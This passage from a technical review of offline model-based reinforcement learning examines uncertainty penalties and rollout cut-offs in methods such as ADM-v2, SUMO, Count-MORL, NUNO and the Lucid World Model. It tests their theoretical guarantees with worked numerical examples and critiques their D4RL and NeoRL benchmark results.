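The value target becomes r + γQ(s′, a′) − βU, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In an example with γ = 0.99 and β = 2.5, the setting for Walker2d with medium data, both actions earn a reward of 1, and the next state is worth 100 after the familiar action and 100.5 after the unfamiliar one. Without the penalty, the targets are 100.0 for the familiar action and 100.5 for the unfamiliar one. The penalty lowers them to 99.96 and 99.43, so the familiar action now has the higher target. In practice, the program subtracts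 βU from the imagined reward, as MOPO does with its own penalty.

This signal can be large even when the model is perfect. If an environment adds random noise with a variance of 1 to the state at every step, a correct model predicts variances of 1, 2 and 3 for jumps of one, two and three steps. The means also differ, because a recent state includes noise that had not yet occurred at an older one. With m = 3, ADM's formula gives about 2.44 on average, where a perfect one-step ensemble would give 1, and more data would not lower the 2.44. The problem is worse in ADM-v2 because its timelines restart from their own samples and drift apart for the whole rollout. The ADMPO paper lists highly random environments as a limitation, but the D4RL locomotion tasks don't test this because they are deterministic.

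### What the theorems assume

Theorem 3.1 in the ADM-v2 paper states that βU is at least as large as the error in the value target at every state and action. As in MOPO's derivation, misplacing a share D of the probability changes the target by at most D × γr_max/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that D never exceeds bU, for some constant b, and sets β to bγr_max/(1 − γ). The theorem depends entirely on this assumption, which is MOPO's admissibility condition with an adjustable scale.

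The theorem requires a bound that never fails. Lin and colleagues take a correlation of 0.928 between uncertainty and error as a sign that the assumption holds, but a correlation describes only the general trend.

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, the assumption is also far more demanding than it looks. The real next state is a single point, and the model's normal distribution assigns zero probability to any single point, so D is 1 everywhere, however accurate the prediction is. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a penalty of at least 99 at every step. The penalties in the example above were 0.04 and 1.07, so even if they work, the theorem doesn't explain why.

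A second theorem limits the gap between a policy's real return and its return in the model:

gap ≤ 2γr_max·δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)] + 2γr_max·ε / (1 − γ)² + 4r_max·ε / (1 − γ)

Here δ bounds the average share of probability that the model misplaces on jumps of up to m steps, and ε is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. With m = 1, the first term becomes the familiar bound for a one-step model. The any-step bound is tighter if δ is less than (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) times the one-step error. For m = 5 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 4.9, so five-step predictions can have almost five times the error of one-step predictions and still give a tighter bound.

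If the one-step error is 0.001, δ is 0.003 and r_max is 1, the first term is 19.8 for the one-step model and 12.1 for the any-step model. Lin and colleagues found a value of m that met the condition on almost all of 12 D4RL datasets, though they compared prediction errors, not shares of probability. The terms containing ε are the same for both models and are usually much larger. If ε is 0.01, they add up to 202, which is more than twice the largest possible difference in returns (100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1). The bound gives a reason to prefer longer jumps but provides almost no information about a policy that has moved away from the data.

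### How well the disagreement tracks error

To measure this, the ADM-v2 paper ran full-horizon rollouts in each model using random actions, a learned policy and the dataset's behaviour. It then calculated the correlation between uncertainty and error:

| Data | ADM-v2 | ADM | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.576 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.588 |
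| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.535 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.607 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.794 | 0.712 | 0.604 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.721 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.538 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.744 |

Both any-step models beat the ensemble on every dataset, but much of the gap depends on rollout length. In ten-step rollouts on Hopper with medium data, the ensemble's correlation was 0.928, against 0.977 for ADM-v2 and 0.971 for ADM. The ADMPO paper found similar gaps on two medium-replay datasets, with correlations of 0.98 for ADM and 0.94 and 0.91 for the ensemble. The ensemble's signal was still good at the short horizons most methods use.

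The ADM-v2 paper does not define the error it plots. If it is the distance from the real trajectory, it accumulates from the start of the rollout. ADM-v2's predictions from different past states also accumulate drift, whereas ensemble members all predict from the same imagined state and can disagree only about the next step. This difference would favour ADM-v2 at long horizons, but it can't fully explain the results, because the original ADM compares predictions from only the last few imagined states and still does well.

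Mixing random actions with sensible ones makes a high correlation easier to get, since a signal can achieve it just by separating the two kinds of action. The learned policy was also trained with the penalty, so it tends to stay where uncertainty is low. Lu and colleagues ran a harder test, using policies that had learned to exploit the model. Neither any-step paper reports such a test.

### Longer rollouts, worse policies

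The table shows average scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets and on nine from NeoRL. ADMPO's short rollouts lasted 2 to 50 steps. MOREC, an earlier method, trains a network called a discriminator to tell imagined transitions from recorded ones, and uses it to make the imagined ones more reliable. The recurrent baseline is a GRU model that also takes its own predicted states as input.

| Model | D4RL, short rollouts | D4RL, full horizon | NeoRL, short rollouts | NeoRL, full horizon |
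| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADM-v2 | – | 87.6 | – | 79.0 |
| ADM (ADMPO) | 81.0 | 56.4 | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| Ensemble (MOPO) | 70.3 | 36.5 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| Recurrent baseline | – | 51.9 | – | 58.1 |
| MOREC | 83.7 | – | 70.3 | – |

ADM-v2 has the highest average score on both benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. Its largest gain on D4RL is on Walker2d with medium data, where it scores 111.6 and the best earlier method in the comparison scores 93.2. Its largest gain on NeoRL is on Hopper with medium data, where it scores 105.2 and MOREC scores 84.1. On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, it scores 67.5, lower than MOPO with short rollouts, which scores 72.1. ADM-v2 can also score well with little data. It still scores 102.6 with 5% of the medium data for Hopper, but with 5% of the medium-replay data it scores 12.7, about the same as the other methods.

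ADMPO loses almost 25 points on D4RL when its rollouts run for the full episode, even though its uncertainty correlates with error at 0.81 on average at that horizon. The recurrent baseline has an average correlation of only 0.58, yet it scores nearly as well as ADM on D4RL and about ten points higher on NeoRL.

A penalty can flag a bad prediction but can't correct it. In a 1,000-step rollout, 95% of the imagined states come after step 50. If the model is reliable for only 50 steps, nearly all of the imagined data is wrong, and an accurate signal will penalise nearly all of it. The policy then has few useful transitions to learn from. Stopping the rollout at step 50 would keep the good data and leave out the rest.

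### Model accuracy, penalty or tuning

An appendix to the ADM-v2 paper helps to separate these explanations. It trains policies on Hopper with medium data at nine penalty strengths and nine rollout horizons. These are some of the full-horizon scores:

| β | ADM-v2 | ADM | Ensemble | Recurrent baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 44.0 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 100.2 | 30.0 |
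| 10 | 88.2 | 80.3 | 49.7 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 107.6 | 66.1 | 102.4 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 107.5 | 55.5 | 103.8 | 104.8 |

With almost no penalty, ADM-v2 scores highest, which suggests that better predictions help on their own. But it leads ADM by only six points, which could easily be noise because scores vary so much between neighbouring settings. Increasing β to 20 adds 38 points to ADM-v2's score, so on this dataset the penalty contributes more to its final score than its accuracy gain over ADM does. There is no run with β = 0, and the same β can penalise models differently because each has its own scale of uncertainty.

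ADM never scores above 80.3 at full horizon, at any penalty strength. With ten-step rollouts it scores at least 99.7 at eight of the nine penalty strengths, so the method works and the long rollouts cause the low scores. The uncertainty estimates of the ensemble and the recurrent baseline correlate much more weakly with error on this dataset, at 0.576 and 0.548, but both methods score above 103 with the strongest penalty. A very strong penalty might make the policy rely mostly on the recorded transitions. EDAC, which has no world model, scores 101.6 on the same dataset.

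These scores also cast doubt on the main comparison. In the full-horizon results used to compute the averages, the recurrent baseline scores 52.1 on this dataset, half its score at β = 50. The paper lists separate settings for ADM-v2 on every dataset, with β between 0.05 and 100, but none for the other full-horizon models. Those models would probably have done better with the same tuning, so the claim that only ADM-v2 can train good policies at full horizon is too strong.

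The rollout horizon matters independently of the penalty. With β = 0.05, ADM-v2's score rises from 1.1 with one-step rollouts to 90.2 with 20 steps. Raising β to 50 leaves the one-step score at 1.1. These results are expected if edge-of-reach states cause the failure, because longer rollouts remove them. But better long-range predictions don't always improve the policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* found no clear gain in policy training from a robot model that stayed coherent for longer.

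Ablations with short rollouts in the ADMPO paper suggest that the variety of the predictions also contributes to performance. On nine D4RL datasets, ADMPO averages 96.9 when it picks one of the m predictions at random at each step. Averaging the predictions instead lowers the score to 65.6, and always starting from the oldest state lowers it to 84.6. Random choice probably makes errors harder to exploit, as switching between networks does in MOPO.

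The choice of uncertainty measure matters less. Replacing the full formula with the largest predicted standard deviation cuts the score on Hopper with medium data from 107.4 to 55.6, but the average across the other eight datasets falls only from 95.5 to 94.1. Measuring disagreement between predictions from different starting points therefore seems essential only for Hopper with medium data and almost unnecessary elsewhere, at least when the model still makes varied predictions.

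With m = 1, the formula reduces to the predicted variance of a single one-step network. Scores on four Hopper and Walker2d datasets fall to between 5.3 and 23.3, compared with 93.2 to 107.4 for m = 5. Models that always jump a fixed number of steps do about as badly, even with five-step jumps, so feeding predictions back less often is not enough. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they retuned β for these runs, and setting m to 1 removes the variety, the disagreement and the longer jumps together.

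### Estimating a policy's return without running it

Off-policy evaluation uses only recorded data to estimate how well a given policy would perform. With a world model, the simplest method is to run the policy in the model for whole episodes and average the returns. This method applies no penalty for uncertainty, so it tests the model's accuracy separately from its uncertainty signal.

Lin and colleagues used DOPE, a benchmark of policies with known real returns, on 15 tasks with the same three simulated bodies. Regret is the real return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimated return instead of the best one. Fitted Q-evaluation, in the first row, learns a value function for the policy directly from the data.

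| Method | Normalised error | Rank correlation | Normalised regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent baseline | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| ADM | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

ADM-v2 has the best score on all three averages, which is good evidence that its long rollouts are more accurate. The results vary a lot between tasks. On Hopper with medium data, ADM-v2's rank correlation is 0.89, but its normalised error of 0.58 is about the same as the ensemble's 0.59. On Walker2d with expert data, its rank correlation is only 0.15.

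DOPE's policies were not trained in these models, so the DOPE results can't show whether policies trained in a model would exploit its errors. The paper partly addresses this by tracking real and estimated returns while policies train in each model, using the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. Only ADM-v2's estimates stayed close to the real returns. As with MOReL, this is fairly direct evidence that the policies did not exploit the model's errors, though it covers only two datasets and policies trained with a penalty.

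Estimates this good could help choose β offline. The ADMPO paper recommends raising β until the Q-values are no longer too high, but checking that requires knowing the real returns. ADM-v2's return estimates might replace the real returns in this check. Lin and colleagues suggest using the estimates to select the final policy, but they report no experiment that chose β this way.

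## Measuring distance from the recorded data

An any-step model's uncertainty estimate measures only how much its predictions disagree with each other, so it can be low even when they are all wrong. Another approach compares each imagined transition with the recorded ones and treats it as uncertain if none is similar. This needs no second prediction, so in principle it works with a single model, but most methods that use it still generate rollouts with an ensemble.

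### Finding the nearest recorded transition

*SUMO* (search-based uncertainty estimation for model-based offline RL) does this most directly. It joins the state, action and next state of an imagined transition into one list of numbers and does the same for every recorded transition. It then finds the recorded list at the smallest Euclidean distance D and sets the uncertainty to

u = ln(D + 1)

Adding 1 keeps u from falling below zero. The search requires no training, and fast GPU search software makes it practical for datasets of about a million transitions.

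Suppose a cart on a track always receives the same push, which moves it 0.5 to the right. The action never changes, so each transition is a point in two dimensions, the position before the push and the position after. The recordings contain three transitions: 1.0 to 1.5, 2.0 to 2.5 and 3.0 to 3.5. A bumper at 3.6 throws the cart back to 2.0, but the cart never reached it in the recordings.

| Imagined transition | Nearest recorded transition | D | u | Real next position | Model error |
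| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 2.1 to 4.1 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| −2.0 to −1.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 4.24 | 1.66 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 3.7 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The first two rows show why the search should include the next state. Both start from the same familiar position, so searching over only states and actions would give them the same distance, 0.1. The last two rows show the method's weakness. A correct prediction gets the highest uncertainty in the table because it is far from the data, and the worst prediction gets a low uncertainty because it is close.

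### What the distance estimates

The logarithm comes from a standard way of estimating density. If the nearest recorded neighbour of an imagined transition is at distance D, a ball centred on the imagined transition that just reaches this neighbour has volume V·Dᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball reaches one of the N recorded transitions, so the estimated density is 1/(N·V·Dᵈ). The negative logarithm of this density is d·ln D plus a constant, so a large distance means that transitions of this kind are rare in the recordings.

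*SUMO* interprets this as the cross entropy between the model's dynamics and the recorded dynamics, which is high when the model predicts next states that are improbable under the recorded dynamics. But that cross entropy depends on how probable the next state is given the state and action, while the ball measures the density of the whole transition, which can be low simply because the state and action are rare, as with the cart at −2.0.

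The paper's guarantee for stopping rollouts also has a gap. It limits the share of misplaced probability to √(H/2), where H is the cross entropy, but this bound requires the entropy of the model's prediction to be at least zero. This holds for discrete outcomes, but a narrow continuous distribution has negative entropy. SUMO treats each predicted state as a single point, which has an entropy of minus infinity. The case for using the distance on robots therefore depends on experiments.

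### From distance to penalty or cut-off

SUMO replaces MOPO's ensemble penalty. It divides each u by the largest u, multiplies the result by the maximum reward, and subtracts this penalty from the imagined reward with a weight of λ = 1. If the cart's rewards go up to 1, the four penalties are 0.08, 0.44, 1.00 and 0.15. The transition farthest from the data sets the scale, so a single outlier weakens the penalty on every other transition.

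An adapted version of MOReL ends a rollout when u exceeds five times the largest value that any recorded transition gets when SUMO compares it with the others. Because u is a logarithm, this allows distances more than five times the largest recorded distance. If the most isolated recorded transition is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, rollouts can continue until D reaches (1 + 1)⁵ − 1, or 31 units. On the one HalfCheetah dataset used to compare multipliers, five worked better than one or ten.

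Both versions also draw 90% of each training batch from the recorded data, which limits the harm from bad imagined transitions. Both keep an ensemble of seven dynamics models to reduce prediction error, so the results don't show that policy optimisation works without one. Replacing the ensemble penalty with the search cut MOPO's average training time from 7 hours 23 minutes to 6 hours 41 minutes. The paper warns, however, that the search becomes computationally demanding as the data grow in size and dimension.

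### Better correlation with error, but a weak baseline

To test the signal, the *SUMO* paper trained a policy in the learned model without any penalty and ran it for 100 imagined steps from each of 100 recorded states. It then replayed every imagined state and action in the simulator to measure the model's one-step error. Averaged over 15 D4RL datasets, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.83 for SUMO, 0.70 for MOPO's penalty and 0.71 for MOReL's. SUMO had the highest correlation on 11 of the 15.

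This is a harder test than replaying recorded behaviour, because nothing discouraged the policy from exploiting the model. But long rollouts mix small early errors with huge late ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The scores also improved. The table gives averages over the same 15 datasets:

| Method | With its own uncertainty estimate | With SUMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOPO | 59.7 | 69.3 |
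| MOReL, adapted version | 72.2 | 80.3 |
| MOReL | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| MOBILE | 85.6 | 88.2 |

The gain from SUMO is smallest for the strongest method, and MOPO's score without SUMO is low. On the 12 datasets that most papers use, MOPO with SUMO averages 61.4, while the tuned MOPO in the comparison by Sims and colleagues averages 70.3 with an ordinary ensemble penalty. The baselines also kept the default settings from their original papers, so they may have trained on a different share of recorded data.

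Across the 15 datasets, SUMO's improvement in rank correlation over MOPO's penalty has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the improvement in MOPO's score. If better error detection caused the gains, they should be largest where the rank correlation improved most. On Walker2d with medium-replay data, the rank correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.88, but the score fell from 74.8 to 70.3. On Hopper with medium-expert data, the rank correlation rose only from 0.71 to 0.75, while the score rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Some of the benefit may instead come from lowering the values of edge-of-reach states.

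### Counting similar states and actions

Count-MORL, introduced in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism* (Kim and Oh, 2023), replaces the distance with a count of how often each state-action pair appears in the data. Its penalty is based on a theorem that assumes a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one. Under that assumption, if a pair appears n times, the share of probability that the model misplaces there is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by √n. The penalty is therefore β/√n, or β if the pair never appears. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.5 for a pair that appears four times and 0.1 for one that appears 100 times.

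A robot almost never returns to the same joint angles, so Count-MORL has to group similar pairs. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, turns the dynamics model's internal features into between 16 and 80 numbers from 0 to 1. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives a binary code, and n is the number of recorded pairs with the same code. The length of the code determines how similar pairs must be to be counted together. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so a million evenly spread transitions would average about 15 per code. With 80 bits, nearly every transition would have its own code.

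This method also uses an ensemble. Each dynamics model has its own codes, and Count-MORL uses either the average of their counts or that average plus or minus half a standard deviation. Kim and Oh suggest the lower count when the recorded behaviour is poor. This raises the penalty on recorded state-action pairs but leaves it at β for unseen ones, so the policy is penalised relatively less for leaving the data.

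Their guarantee allows for errors in the count but is very sensitive to them. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and approximate counting changes the error bound by at most 0.01. The penalised return can then exceed the real return by up to 99, about half the full range of possible returns.

On 8×8 grids, the codes reproduced the true count of every state-action pair, but telling apart the few pairs in such a grid is much easier than grouping robot states usefully. On D4RL, Kim and Oh report the best or a competitive score on 10 of 12 datasets, including 41.0 on HalfCheetah with random data, where MOPO scores 34.0. They chose from 120 possible combinations of two rollout lengths, four values of β, five code lengths and three counting rules. In *SUMO*'s own tests on six datasets, counts and distances had the same average rank correlation with error, 0.83, so the choice between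 them may matter less than the tuning.

### Noise that grows away from the data

A neural stochastic differential equation can build the distance into the model itself. It predicts the change in the state over a short time Δt as a steady drift plus random noise:

s′ = s + f(s, a)Δt + g(s, a)√Δt·ξ

Here f is the drift, g is the size of the noise and ξ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL* (Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu, 2025) proposes NUNO, a method that splits g into two parts. The first is a learned noise level for aleatoric uncertainty. The second rises with η, a learned proxy for distance from the data, up to a fixed maximum. NUNO trains only one dynamics model and needs no search during rollouts.

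The average distance to all recorded points is a poor choice for η when the data form clusters. If half the points are at 0 and half are at 10, the average distance is 5 at both clusters and everywhere between them. NUNO trains η to be close to zero and flat at recorded points and to curve upwards just around them. This training samples only points near the data, so it doesn't guarantee that η keeps rising farther out. The trained η separated the data from their surroundings in three two-dimensional examples, but Koprulu and colleagues leave formal proofs to future work.

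NUNO subtracts λη from the reward and ends a rollout when the sum of η along it exceeds a threshold based on recorded sequences. The table gives average scores with learned rewards and with the environment's true reward function:

| Datasets | NUNO, learned rewards | NUNO, true rewards | MOBILE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL, random (3) | 44.7 | 51.2 | 29.7 |
| D4RL, other (9) | 94.9 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
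| NeoRL (9) | 68.0 | 70.6 | 60.7 |

NUNO's lead on D4RL comes entirely from the random datasets, where the penalty weight λ was 0.001, compared with 1 on the other nine datasets. The penalty was practically off where the method gained most, so it can't explain the lead. The model's accuracy is a more likely explanation. The model includes some physics, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, and its predictions over long horizons were far more accurate than an ensemble's on most datasets. Koprulu and colleagues also report the best score each run reached during training, as Benechehab and colleagues did.

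The penalty did matter on medium-expert data. Replacing η with the ordinary learned noise level lowered the score from 97.0 to 10.5 on HalfCheetah and from 113.2 to 48.3 on Walker2d, while the score on Hopper stayed at about 112. Within the same model, distance therefore worked clearly better than predicted variance on two of three tasks. However, both signals used λ = 1, so a difference in scale could account for part of the drop.

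There is less evidence that η tracks error. η was highest for random actions and lowest for recorded ones, and it fell towards its level for recorded actions as policies trained. This shows that the policies moved closer to the data, but Koprulu and colleagues don't report how η correlates with the model's error.

### Judging a stretch of the rollout

A series of plausible transitions can add up to an implausible trajectory. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) therefore measures the distance of the last eight transitions together. An encoder compresses the nine states and eight actions in this window into a code of 64 numbers. It is trained to give similar codes to nearby windows from the same recorded trajectory and dissimilar codes to windows from different trajectories.

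The signal is the average distance from the window's code to the codes of its ten nearest recorded windows. If a new transition takes this distance above the 95th percentile for recorded windows, the rollout ends and the policy never trains on that transition. Each rollout starts with seven recorded transitions in the window, and imagined ones gradually replace them. Rollouts last at most ten steps and averaged 6.2 on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 3.7 on Walker2d. About half the window is therefore still recorded data when a typical Walker2d rollout ends.

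The signal itself needs no ensemble, but the method still has one, because seven networks generate the rollouts. The experiments used 100 of the 1,000 recorded episodes in each medium dataset and a training algorithm that also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Imagined data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4 ± 3.6 | 61.2 ± 5.4 | 58.7 ± 4.2 |
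| Always 5 steps | 84.6 ± 2.1 | 79.8 ± 3.1 | 75.2 ± 2.7 |
| Always 10 steps | 78.9 ± 8.7 | 72.1 ± 10.3 | 69.4 ± 9.1 |
| Stopped by ensemble disagreement | 86.4 ± 2.6 | 81.7 ± 3.3 | 77.8 ± 3.0 |
| Stopped by window distance | 88.1 ± 1.8 | 85.4 ± 2.6 | 81.9 ± 2.4 |
| None, but all 1,000 recorded episodes | 93.2 ± 1.1 | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 88.7 ± 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from using imagined data at all. Window distance beats ensemble disagreement by only 1.7 to 4.1 points, and with five runs the HalfCheetah difference could easily be noise.

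Its advantage in detecting bad rollouts looks much larger. On HalfCheetah, Kim and Sreenath compared four scores with each rollout's accumulated error. Detection is the probability that a high-error rollout scores higher than a low-error one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Correlation with error | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| One-step error | 0.58 | 0.72 |
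| Nearest-neighbour distance between windows | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Distance between learned window codes | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The plot behind this comparison has one point per step, averaged over rollouts. Both the error and the distance rise with every step, so if the correlations come from these averages, the step count would also correlate very well with the error. The detection figures are more informative, but the rollouts are open-loop. The model's predictions don't influence the actions, so no policy was steering towards the model's errors.

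The last two rows of the table come closest to an ablation of the signal, and they suggest that the learned code helps. Kim and Sreenath don't test a single-transition distance like SUMO's, so it is unclear how much looking at eight transitions helps. They also report no policy scores for other window lengths, thresholds or encoders. Because the window includes actions, a policy that finds a better sequence of actions than the recorded one may trigger the cut-off even where the model is right.

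### Distance is not error

Distance limits the model's error, as MOPO's guarantee requires, only under an extra assumption about smoothness. Suppose the distance between an imagined state-action pair and its recorded neighbour is D, and that the model's prediction and the real next state change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. Then

error at the imagined pair ≤ error at the neighbour + (L₁ + L₂)·D

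Between 3.0 and 3.2, the cart's predicted next position rises by 0.2, so L₁ is 1. The real next position drops from 3.5 to 2.0, so L₂ is 7.5. With D = 0.2, the limit is 8.5 × 0.2, or 1.7, which is exactly the model's error. A penalty of 8.5 per unit of distance would cover that error, but at −2.0, three units from the data, the same penalty would be 25.5 even though the prediction is perfect. Walking robots have the same problem whenever a foot touches the ground.

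Models can also be accurate far from their data, especially when they include some physics. *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data* (2023), a forerunner of NUNO, used its model to fly a six-rotor drone at nearly double the speeds and angles in the recordings. A strict limit on distance from the data would have ruled out those flights.

The distance also depends on how each variable is scaled. Suppose a joint's angle typically varies by 0.1 in the data and its velocity by 2. One recorded transition differs from the imagined one by 0.3 in angle, and another differs by 1 in velocity. The first is closer in raw units, but its difference is three times the typical variation, while the second's is only half. SUMO's formula adds up the raw differences, whereas Kim and Sreenath first rescale every variable by its spread. Neither method accounts for which variables affect the dynamics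 most.

High dimension makes all of this worse. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2ᵈ times as much data, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A HalfCheetah transition has 40 numbers, but 17 of them are the next state, which is determined by the other 23, so d is at most 23. At d = 23, halving the distance would take about eight million times as much data. Coordinated movement probably varies in far fewer directions, which may be why nearest neighbours work on these tasks.

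The *SUMO* paper addresses this mainly by including the next state in the distance calculation, which raised the average rank correlation with error from 0.63 to 0.83 on six datasets. This change detects predictions unlike anything recorded, but not a plausible mistake like the one at the bumper. The choice of distance measure hardly mattered, with average scores of 75.8 for Euclidean distance, 75.5 for Manhattan distance and 74.3 for cosine similarity. The paper reports no similar test of scaling.

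Distance also has an advantage over predicted variance because it doesn't depend on how well a network has learned to estimate uncertainty. Koprulu and colleagues similarly argue that networks trained only to predict may discard information about how far an input is from the data. The drawback is that the distance to a recorded state and action stays the same however much the model improves.

For high-dimensional data, the *SUMO* paper suggests first compressing transitions with a random network that roughly preserves distances. Count-MORL and In-Distribution Imagination already compare learned features, as do nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis readouts on latent states. But using learned features reintroduces feature collapse, which can make an unfamiliar transition look close to the data.

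## Learning how much evidence supports each predicted transition

A network could output, with each prediction, an estimate of how much recorded experience supports it, instead of measuring distance from the data. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) build such an estimate into models like Dreamer without adding parameters or network passes. Their Lucid World Model detected changed mazes and random actions better than the other readouts they tested. It is much less clear that the estimate would stop a policy from exploiting the model, because they trained no policy purely from recordings and their way of using the estimate lets the value function learn the model's mistakes.

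### Evidence behind a categorical prediction

The version of Dreamer that they modify has a latent state with 32 variables, each with 32 possible classes. For each variable, the last layer of the transition network, called the head, outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

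The probabilities therefore don't show how much data lies behind them. The network can predict 75% both for a transition that led to one class three times out of four and for another that did so 3,000 times out of 4,000. It may also make a sharp prediction for a state and action that never occurred together, by extrapolating from recordings in which they occurred separately.

The Lucid World Model treats the logits as amounts of evidence. It converts each logit ℓᵢ into a positive number eᵢ = ln(1 + exp ℓᵢ) and adds these up to get the total evidence S. Its uncertainty signal, which Wen and colleagues call doubt, is

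u = W/(W + S)

where W is a fixed weight, usually 2. Evidence totals of 198, 18 and 2 give doubts of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. With K classes, the predicted probability of class i is

pᵢ = (1 − u)eᵢ/S + u/K

so a share u of the probability goes equally to all the classes, and the rest follows the evidence.

These formulas come from the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameters, here eᵢ + W/K, behave like counts. As they grow, the distribution concentrates around its mean, so a narrower range of probabilities remains plausible.

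Suppose a table held a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair and updated it by Bayes' rule. The evidence eᵢ would then be the number of times class i had followed that pair. With three classes and counts of 6, 2 and 0, S is 8, the doubt is 0.2, and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. A pair that never occurred would have a doubt of 1.

Dreamer's ordinary head gives a uniform distribution 1% of the weight in every prediction. In these terms, it assigns 198 units of evidence to every transition, including those absent from its data.

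### Why the prediction loss leaves the total free

A neural network is not a table, and nothing in the usual training loss makes S behave like a count. That loss compares the predicted probabilities with the latent state inferred from the next observation. Many different amounts of evidence give the same probabilities:

| Evidence for each class | Total evidence | Doubt | Predicted probabilities |
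| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 |
| 12.67, 4.67, 0.67 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 |
| 132.67, 52.67, 12.67 | 198 | 0.01 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 |

All three rows have the same prediction loss, so Wen and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra loss term that penalises evidence. It measures how far the predicted Dirichlet distribution is from one with no evidence. For fixed probabilities, the penalty grows with S, so the first row has the smallest penalty. No smaller S can produce those probabilities, because the third class already has no evidence.

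In the paper's theory, training reaches this minimum for every transition. The doubt then equals K times the probability of the least likely class, which is 3 × 0.067 = 0.2 in the example. So in theory doubt is a readout of the prediction, although Wen and colleagues contrast it with such readouts.

The doubt has an advantage over entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. If two of 32 classes are equally likely and the rest are almost impossible, the entropy is well above zero but the doubt stays near its minimum, which is the right response to randomness that the model has learned. But if all 32 classes are equally likely, the doubt stays at 1 even after a million recorded transitions, when a count would give 0.000002. Wen and colleagues did not test the smallest predicted probability as a rival readout, so their results don't show whether the evidence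 total adds anything to that probability.

### The case against evidential learning

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that its losses do not train a network to report epistemic uncertainty accurately. A training example records what happened, but it doesn't include the level of uncertainty the network should report.

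Some of these methods average the loss over the predicted distribution. That loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, so the network's output indicates complete certainty however few examples it has. A regulariser can prevent this, but then its weight largely determines the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues calculated how uncertain the best prediction is after ten tosses of a fair coin, on a scale where 9.97 is total ignorance. The uncertainty was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.38 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.96 with a weight of 10.

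In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also examine losses that depend only on the mean prediction, as the Lucid model's does. They prove that such a loss does not determine the total of a Dirichlet distribution's parameters. In their simulations, repeated training runs on the same data gave very different parameters. They also trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh datasets to measure how much predictions vary with the data. The evidential estimates differed substantially from that variation, especially where there were no training data, which is where uncertainty estimates matter most for offline policy optimisation.

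More data may not help either. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for a common family of evidential losses, the ideal network assigns the same total evidence to every training input. That total is the inverse of the regulariser's weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives 100 units of evidence whether there are a thousand examples or a million. In their experiments, more data improved accuracy but hardly changed the estimated epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues also found an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, but their own theorem supports a similar conclusion.

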